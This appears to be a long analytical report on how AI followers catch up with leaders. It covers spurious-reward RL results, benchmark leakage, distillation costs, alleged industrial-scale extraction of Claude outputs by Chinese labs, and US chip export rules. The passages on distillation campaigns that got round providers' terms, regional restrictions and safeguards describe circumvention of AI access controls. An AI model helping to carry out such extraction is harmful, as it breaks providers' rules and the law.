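| The correct answer | 29.1 |
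| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Correct rewards produced a 29-point gain, and random rewards produced almost three quarters as much. A team that tested only correct rewards might have credited the whole gain to its recipe.

The effect depended on the base model and the test. Llama and OLMo models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell with random or wrong rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

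Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%.

The team then tested whether the habit caused the improvement. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team gave the box reward only to answers without Python, the gain disappeared. But wrong-answer rewards still improved scores on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so the habit can't be the only explanation.

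It is surprising that random rewards favour any habit, because GRPO compares each answer with others in its group, so random rewards push good and bad answers up and down equally on average. Shao and colleagues suspected that the clip function caused the bias. With a clipping limit of 0.2, an update can raise a common token's probability from 50% to 60%, but a rare token's only from 1% to 1.2%, before the incentive to raise it further disappears. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to do. When the team turned clipping off, the results varied by chance from run to run.

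### The replies

One reply was that the reported starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly. Better prompts and settings could have produced the same gains as training. Shao's team had reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards.

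Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each question, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, both models' completion rates were zero. The team then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved it, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it.

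Training with correct rewards also made the model perform better on those problems than its base version could. This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning never adds ability, although the paper otherwise supports the sceptics.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the memory explanation and proposes that bad rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. But leaked test questions cannot explain all the gains, since Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They calculated that the effect of clipping is too weak to teach the model anything directly. They propose instead that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so training harms it less.

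Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea with two versions of OLMo-2. One came from the end of pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after Ai2 had begun "mid-training" on a selected mix of high-quality and task-focused data. The team gave both versions exactly the same saved answers with the same random rewards, so neither had fewer wrong answers to learn from. The later version still gained more:

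| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Later version's best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 points | +4.5 points | 13.5% → 80.0% |
| Later version | +2.9 points | +13.7 points | 13.5% → 57.0% |

The best runs show very large gains, but each is one of 16, and the average gains are much smaller. Random rewards cannot replace correct ones. The base model's history matters a lot, and this finding is more useful to a follower. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached at most 8.5% and the other 55%. A follower could not have told from their starting scores which was worth training.

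Lambert had suspected something like this in January 2025, when he doubted that R1-Zero's method would work on older base models that had seen no instructions and answers in pre-training. Part of the know-how for making a reasoning model therefore lies in choosing the data used near the end of the base model's training. A team that downloads a Qwen model benefits from this know-how without learning it.

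When Shao's team revised its abstract in February 2026, it added that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements". That doubt applies to some of the cheap reproductions. Sky-T1's six-point gain was on MATH-500, the benchmark with the strongest signs of leakage. DeepScaleR's main result was on the 2024 AIME. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the questions from that exam but none from the 2025 edition. Both projects started from models related to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though not from that exact model. TinyZero's result is less open to this doubt because anyone can generate new puzzles for its number game.

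### Knowledge that spreads without a paper

DeepSeek had no paper to copy when it developed R1. Epoch AI lists several ways a leader's knowledge can reach followers without publication: researchers gossip or change employers, and outsiders reconstruct methods from public information. Showing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first runner did it.

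The best-measured example is the reproduction of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which won the CASP14 prediction contest in late 2020. At the time, DeepMind had described its design only in outline. Outsiders knew that the system worked directly from sets of related protein sequences, used attention, and had a component for building three-dimensional structures. They did not know the exact architecture, the loss function or the training methods.

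Within seven months, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold from this outline. It published its work on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold had an average TM-score of 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI read both scores off a chart, so they are approximate.

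RoseTTAFold fell about twice as far short of a perfect score as AlphaFold 2 did. Its team trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, using perhaps half as much computing as DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates. The difference in computing could therefore explain some of the gap, although Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 also used its computing more efficiently. Good researchers with a rough outline of AlphaFold 2 were able to come most of the way to matching it, and the unpublished details probably accounted for much of the remaining gap.

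Outsiders who wanted to copy o1 similarly had little more than OpenAI's announcement to go on. This was enough for DeepSeek, which had its own algorithm and a strong base model, but the Shanghai lab spent its first weeks on tree search. A hint is more useful to a developer that already has the skill and computing power to test several interpretations of it.

Researchers who change employers could bring details that an announcement leaves out. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from leading companies to less well-funded ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but that many move the other way, especially from universities. R1 is not a good example of know-how spreading through hiring, since DeepSeek reportedly recruited only within China.

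In the fastest reported case, Anthropic rebuilt reasoning training within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Epoch AI's analysis describes this as plausible but bases it on word of mouth and names no source. Even if the account is true, Anthropic may already have been working on something similar, and two weeks might have been enough for a working experiment but not a finished product. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after o1.

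Epoch AI cites one study of research spillovers in other industries, in which a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of the ability to copy a rival's model, but the result suggests that companies get some, though not all, of the value of research they haven't paid for.

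## Training on a stronger model's outputs

A follower that can use a stronger model can acquire many of its abilities without finding out how the leader trained it. In this process, called distillation, the follower sends the model questions, collects the worked answers and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce them. The follower needs no recipe for reinforcement learning, because the leader has already used one to train the model that produced the answers. It also needs no long training run in which a model learns from millions of its own attempts.

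### What the examples cost

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer thousands of tokens long and receives one score for the whole answer. In distillation, the student model predicts each token of the teacher's answer, so a 5,000-token solution provides 5,000 corrections. The student can also learn from problems it cannot yet solve by imitating the teacher's solutions, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning learns nothing from a problem if it makes, say, 16 attempts and they all fail.

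DeepSeek's smaller models show how little data this kind of training takes. While training R1, DeepSeek had an intermediate version answer a large set of problems several times each, then kept only the correct answers and removed those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. It used this set first to train R1 and then to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens, 92% of which are mathematics and programming.

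Epoch AI rounds the set to 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. At R1's launch price of $2.20 per million tokens, a follower could have bought that much text for $8,800. The exact number of tokens would have cost about $9,500. Both figures cover only the examples worth keeping, and a follower that had to discard half the reasoning examples would have paid about $18,000. DeepSeek spent $10,000 creating its own fine-tuning data, which is in the same range.

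Training on the examples is also cheap. DeepSeek trained each student on the full set two or three times. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the computation in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The text already exists, so no GPU time is spent generating it during training. If the GPUs reached the 23% utilisation of DeepSeek's pre-training, the job would take 2,000 to 3,000 GPU-hours and cost $4,000 to $6,000. The examples and training together would cost about $13,000 to $16,000, compared with $294,000 for R1's reasoning training.

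The follower still has to supply good questions. DeepSeek could filter R1's answers only because it had problems with known solutions or tests, and it used its chatbot V3 to judge answers that a simple rule could not check. Collecting such problems is a part of the recipe that a follower cannot buy along with the stronger model's outputs, but it is much easier than keeping a large reinforcement learning run stable.

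### Text or probabilities

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every token it could write next. For example, the teacher might give "12" a 70% chance and "14" a 20% chance. In the looser version, the student trains only on the text the teacher wrote, in this case "12". The probabilities carry more information, but normally only someone who holds the teacher's weights can obtain them in full, while any customer can collect the text.

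R1's students almost certainly learned from example text, not from the full probabilities as Epoch AI states in a footnote to its analysis of followers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, also says the students were trained by supervised fine-tuning. The students are Qwen and Llama models, which divide text into tokens differently from DeepSeek's models, so the teacher's probabilities would not line up with theirs without extra work.

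The mistake matters because the models distilled from R1 are the best public evidence on what distillation can achieve. If they learned from text alone, a paying customer without access to the teacher's weights could have trained them too. That customer would need a teacher that shows its full reasoning, as R1 does and o1 did not.

### What the students learned

Epoch AI compares R1 with four of its students on AIME, MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level:

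| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of these students came within about seven points of R1 on AIME, and even the smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH. The smallest did worse on GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. It scored only nine points above that, which is about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing. The 32-billion-parameter student kept about four fifths of that advantage.

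The students differ in base model as well as size. DeepSeek built the two smallest on Qwen's specialised mathematics models and the two larger ones on general models. The earlier mathematics training probably raised the small students' scores on AIME and MATH, and at least one of the mathematics models had apparently already been trained on many of the MATH-500 questions.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without distillation, by applying R1-Zero's reinforcement learning method directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that the distilled models did better than DeepSeek's attempts at direct reinforcement learning. On AIME, the directly trained model scored 47%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

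A likely reason is that a large model finds ways of solving problems that a small one rarely finds by itself but can imitate after training on examples. The size of the gap is less certain, because DeepSeek used nearly the same settings for the small model as for one with 20 times as many parameters, and other teams have found that the best settings depend on the base model. Better settings might have closed part of the gap, but finding them would have required a search that distillation avoids.

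A follower can also combine the two methods, as DeepScaleR's team did when it applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5-billion-parameter student.

### What imitation leaves out

A distilled model learns what its training examples cover, so one trained on a set that is 92% mathematics and programming learns little about anything else. A small student also has less room to store what its teacher knows. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad range of abilities. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which would make their scores overstate their general ability. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling facts, as the Shanghai lab's distilled model did.

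Some kinds of distillation are also hard for outsiders to carry out. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, so the smaller models were trained on as much data as the larger one. A customer collecting answers could not easily match that volume. A leading developer can also keep its best model for internal use or selected customers, so that followers can learn only from weaker models.

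Imitation can also fail on long tasks, where small error rates add up. Suppose a student imitates its teacher well enough to take the right action 99% of the time, but cannot recover from a wrong one. On a task with 100 steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, it succeeds only 37% of the time. The teacher's transcripts are of limited help because they show the teacher recovering from its own mistakes, and the student makes different ones. In reinforcement learning, the student works through its own mistakes and is rewarded only if it recovers from them.

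Epoch AI therefore agrees with Nathan Lambert that distillation is unlikely to fully explain models that reason well in many settings. A follower will probably still have to build practice environments, such as software projects with automatic tests, and run large-scale reinforcement learning in them. This requires much of the know-how and computing that distillation seemed to make unnecessary.

A stronger model can lower some of these costs by writing practice tasks, or by grading answers in fields where no program can check them. With grading, the weaker model trains on its own attempts, but its developer still relies on the stronger model to score them. DeepSeek's trouble with helpfulness scores suggests that this kind of grading works only for short training runs.

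### Estimates of the saving

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower reach similar broad capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It describes its evidence as patchy, and each piece of that evidence has problems.

Distillation appears to let models trained on R1's outputs reach a given GPQA score with several times less pre-training, and a given MATH score with at least hundreds of times less. Epoch AI finds it suspicious that the saving varies so much between two tests of the same models. Leaked test questions may explain some of the MATH result. Part of the gain also comes from reasoning training in general, since reinforcement learning without a teacher model would have raised the scores too.

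Epoch AI treats Olmo 3's sixfold reduction in training tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Ai2 also improved other parts of the training.

Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's mini models that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the difference is larger on some benchmarks. OpenAI can use its own models' hidden reasoning and full output probabilities, so its results may be better than an outsider could achieve.

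These savings are hard to compare. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a sixth of the tokens means a sixth of the compute for a model of the same size. A smaller model brings a similar saving only if its developer doesn't train it on more text, and OpenAI has not published how much text its mini models saw. "Several-fold" is a reasonable summary of this evidence, but a saving of twofold or tenfold would not be very surprising.

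Anthropic says frontier companies also routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. These companies can use teacher models that nobody else has access to. A follower's advantage is that another company has paid to develop the teacher.

### The allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of collecting outputs from Claude models on an industrial scale to train their own. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it made the same accusation against Alibaba. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Anthropic called this the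 largest such campaign against it so far, and that it ran from 22 April to 5 June.

The first three columns of the table contain Anthropic's allegations. The last two assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens | Compared with R1's example set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 billion | 0.3 times |
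| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks, tool use, coding | 34 billion | 8 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | 130 billion | 30 times |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, multi-step tasks | 288 billion | 67 times |

The targets for Alibaba come from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

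If these figures are right, MiniMax and Alibaba had far more material than DeepSeek needed to turn Qwen models into capable reasoners. Lambert thought 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's alleged total of 1.5 billion tokens is unlikely to explain much of a frontier model's general ability, though using Claude for grading could still have been useful.

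The training material would also have been cheap. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million, about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025.

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns to a specific company with high confidence, but it has not published the records that would let outsiders check. It also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even if the exchange counts are accurate, they don't show how much of the text the companies used for training or how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, but gave no measurement.

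OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, when it wrote to the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil frontier models. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) lists further American claims that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model and from GPT-4o for the earlier K2, and that Alibaba used several Claude models and GPT-5 for Qwen in late 2025. MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun, faced similar accusations. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, so its answers could have taught K2 facts, style or coding but not long chains of thought.

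Some outsiders look for evidence of such training by counting the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then arranging the models into something like a family tree. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Models can pick up each other's habits from text on the public web, so a resemblance does not prove that a developer collected the outputs deliberately.

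### The replies

Few of the accused companies have answered in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier suspicion about R1, telling its paper's referees that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It added that R1's base model was trained on web pages that may contain AI-generated text.

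On 27 July 2026, after American threats of sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said that accusations of distillation lacked any actual evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said that Chinese models already lead the world in some abilities. It also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. In September it rejected a joint advisory from several US agencies and called distillation a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

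A short interval between releases is evidence that the later model was not built entirely in response to the earlier one, since no company could design and pre-train a large model in a few weeks. But distillation comes near the end of training and can be quick. The 2,000 to 3,000 GPU-hours needed for a 32-billion-parameter student would take about five hours on 512 chips, and even a much larger set of examples would take days or weeks. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower could therefore build its base model independently and still add a rival's latest skills shortly before release.

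The ministry's claim that American and Chinese developers borrow from each other is better supported. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. They usually adapt weights that the Chinese company has published, often under a licence that allows it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

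### How much Chinese models owe to it

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the broadest evidence that does not come from an American AI company, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation in China has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the training data. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training data in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents.

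A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it in training as often as it likes. The examples mostly concern small or specialised models and an American model no longer at the frontier. They establish that the practice is widespread, but they don't show how much it contributes to China's best models.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that China's efficiency gains did not rest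 on engineering alone, which is compatible with both accounts.

The leading Chinese developers could probably now train reasoning models without using American models' outputs. R1-Zero learned to reason from its own attempts, and R1's 800,000 training examples came mostly from DeepSeek's own models. Any company with a strong reasoning model can likewise use its outputs to train the next one. MiniMax and Z.ai also spent several times as much on experiments as on final training runs, which would be hard to explain if they were mainly copying other models' answers.

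Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that this would slow their progress, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distilling Claude. If the account is accurate, a large Chinese company can develop models without distillation. However, nobody outside ByteDance knows how much time it lost, and few of its competitors have as much money to spend to make up for not distilling.

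The effects of American companies' countermeasures are some evidence that Chinese developers still depend on American models' outputs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers, and one of its anonymous sources says the safeguards are partly to blame for a delay to Z.ai's next flagship model. In December 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cited people with direct knowledge who described Chinese companies rushing to collect outputs from Google's latest models instead.

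The rush to Gemini is weak evidence that a rival's outputs greatly improve a company's models. When examples cost around 1% of a research budget, a company has reason to collect them even if the improvement is slight. A delay is stronger evidence because it means the company could not quickly replace what it had lost, but a single delay with several reported causes cannot show how large the loss was. Training the same model with and without a rival's outputs would be a direct test, but none of the accused companies is known to have published one.

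How much developers depend on a stronger model's outputs probably varies by skill. Chinese developers have their own training recipes and teacher models for competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Anthropic's allegations mostly concern software engineering, tool use and other long tasks, for which practice environments are expensive to build and R1 lacked training data. A stronger model's transcripts would save a follower the most work on these tasks, but imitation alone is also least likely to be enough for them.

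## Why computing power still separates developers

A developer that has read the leaders' papers and collected their models' answers still needs chips to train its own models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more.

### The case for computing power

The recipe works only on a strong base model. In Epoch AI's January 2025 analysis of R1, Ege Erdil wrote that having a base model as good, cheap and fast as DeepSeek-V3 was "most of the difficulty" in making the reinforcement learning work. It's unclear whether that difficulty was chips or know-how, since V3's pre-training cost only $5.3 million, partly because of DeepSeek's own engineering.

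Base models have become much more expensive to train since then. Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. That is 4.5 times as many as V3. If the number of parameters active for each token grows in proportion, pre-training at DeepSeek's cost per operation would cost about $24 million on the same 14.8 trillion tokens, and just over $100 million on 4.5 times as many. The larger sum is about half of what Z.ai spent on all its research compute in the year to June 2025.

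The final reinforcement learning run has grown too, and by mid-2025 xAI seemed to be using as much compute for it as for pre-training. A company with a tenth of a leader's chips could easily do a training run like R1-Zero's, but not one like Grok 4's.

Developers also need chips to find out what works, because short trials can lead them to reject the better settings, as Meta's experiments showed. According to Epoch AI, some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Small developers gain less from such inventions, even when everybody knows about them.

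One advantage of having few chips is that a small developer can take more risks on unusual designs, because a failed run costs it less than it costs a company whose runs are many times larger. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's memory-saving attention mechanism and GRPO as examples of good ideas from a company short of compute.

But rich companies can use those ideas too, especially when the inventor publishes its models. Meta's researchers took both the loss function and the fix for rounding errors in their ScaleRL recipe from MiniMax, and Meta had far more chips to apply them with. Researchers also move both to and from rich companies.

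### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

A follower with fewer chips can compete only if it gets more out of each one:

**follower's effective compute ÷ leader's = (follower's chips ÷ leader's chips) × (follower's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency)**

When both companies adopt the same improvement, their relative efficiency doesn't change, and neither does the gap between them. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips has to be ten times as efficient to catch up. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered three ways a follower could achieve this.

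Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a follower to invent better methods than the leader, and thinks the reverse is more likely. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn after adjusting for the cost of living, and the richer companies can also hire away established researchers. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute.

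This track record is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI accepts that the inventions may not have required much computing power. Companies with excellent researchers find it easier to raise money for chips, so talent could explain both the inventions and the computing power.

Copying the leader's methods can at best make a follower equally efficient, and only after a delay. Distillation can do more, because the follower benefits from training that the leader paid for. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold. With a fourfold saving, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would still have only 40% of the leader's effective compute. Epoch AI therefore concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier.

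It holds this view tentatively and doesn't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It also lacks good data on companies' total compute and relies mostly on estimates for individual training runs. It guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same over time, and that this explains why the capability gap has too. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be growing.

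A large stock of chips doesn't guarantee the best model. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably got less out of their compute than models of their size should have, and suspects the same of ByteDance's Doubao Pro. The argument is only that chips matter more than anything else.

### Was R1 a one-off?

R1 is the obvious counterexample, because DeepSeek seems to have matched o1 on many benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute.

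| | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Benchmarks on which it scored higher, out of 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Launch price per million output tokens | $60 | $2.20 |

The prices say little about compute. Erdil put most of the difference down to OpenAI's profit margin.

The estimate for R1 is fairly reliable. Pre-training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rest of the estimate seems to come from Epoch AI's early figure for the reinforcement learning, which was far too high. Correcting that figure would make the gap about twelvefold. The estimate for o1 is much less reliable because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute, and OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption.

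If those assumptions are right, nearly all of the tenfold difference lies in the two base models. Part of it is a real gain in efficiency, since V3 also did better than Llama 3 70B with about half the compute. Another part comes from timing, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, seven months before V3, and methods improved in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given quality of base model fell threefold a year, for example, those seven months would account for a factor of about 1.9.

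The remainder may not be a saving, because R1 didn't match o1 in recalling facts, where the size of the base model matters more than reasoning training. Erdil also expected o1 to be somewhat better overall than the comparison suggests, because companies tend to publish benchmarks on which their own models do well.

The timing of R1 also helped DeepSeek, because the first small amount of reinforcement learning brought a huge improvement. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget can pay for a new method as easily as the leader can when it costs $300,000, but it can't keep up once the leader is spending $300 million on it. OpenAI had already scaled up reinforcement learning tenfold with o3.

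Epoch AI similarly considers it very rare for an original invention to make up for a tenfold compute gap. It names reasoning models as a possible exception, but notes that OpenAI, which invented them, already had plenty of compute. DeepSeek gained ground because it quickly adopted a leader's idea while doing so still took little compute.

So R1 looks mostly, but not entirely, like a one-off. DeepSeek's efficient base model owed little to the new method, and other followers can make similar gains. On 23 November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. Even if that is true, a model with fewer parameters doesn't always need less computation. Developers may keep finding twofold or threefold savings, but a follower would need several at once, and would have to keep them from the leader, to make up for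 a tenfold gap.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

American export controls now test the argument by restricting the supply of chips to developers that already had the know-how. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for years. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, reminded exporters in guidance dated 31 May that they also need a licence to supply such chips to a company located elsewhere if it or its parent company is headquartered in China.

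These restrictions applied to buying chips, so a Chinese developer could still rent computing power from a data centre that owned the chips and kept them in a third country. The New York Times, for example, reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. According to The Information, Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

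The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of renting. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an export licence if the data centre provides too much computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s.

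DeepSeek's published GPU-hours give an idea of what a developer could do within that limit. DeepSeek used H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so the times below should be roughly right. The last two rows use the same assumptions as the cost estimates for a 3-trillion-parameter model.

| Job | GPU-hours | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning training | 147,000 | 8 days |
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7 million | 5 months |
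| Pre-training a model 4.5 times as large on the same amount of text | 12 million | 22 months |
| Pre-training that model on 4.5 times as much text | 53 million | 8 years |

A developer could therefore repeat everything DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1 without anyone needing a licence. It could also run a search for a recipe on the scale of Meta's, which took 400,000 GPU-hours on faster chips. But it could not pre-train a current flagship model quickly enough to be useful. If the limit applies to each data centre separately, as KIberblick's description suggests, a company could run experiments at several sites, but a single large training run is hard to spread across distant data centres.

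### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

On 26 November Reuters reported delays at two Chinese developers, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but had not done so. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

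Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, which would delay its next model, Kimi K4, until about the middle of 2027.

Moonshot is more exposed to the American limit than Z.ai because it rents chips abroad to train its models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Z.ai has its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips and is already partly in operation. Moonshot has been trying harder to rent capacity in Europe, where the limit also applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

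Moonshot has had less trouble replacing its source of training examples. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, nearly seven times the number it had given in February. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to Reuters. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work.

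GLM-5.5 missed its target, but the chip rule can explain little of that delay because it came into force only 11 days before the end of the month. Unless data centres had already begun turning Chinese customers away, the delay had other causes, apparently including the loss of a stronger model's outputs. This counts against the idea that computing power is all that holds followers back. Moonshot's 12-month delay, by contrast, is a forecast of what would happen if it lost all its overseas chips, which it hasn't.

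The forecast still helps show how much compute matters. If the time between releases depended only on the number of chips, a doubling of that time would mean that Moonshot gets half its computing power abroad. Even without that half, it would expect to keep releasing major models, but more slowly.

Losing chips and losing access to a teacher model also compound each other, because distillation reduces the compute a follower needs. If distillation had cut Moonshot's compute needs to a quarter, losing it along with half the company's chips would reduce its effective compute to an eighth. Both restrictions tightened during the same autumn, so nobody can work out from these reports how much each contributes. A developer with plenty of chips but no access to rivals' outputs would make a better test, as would one with access to those outputs but few chips.

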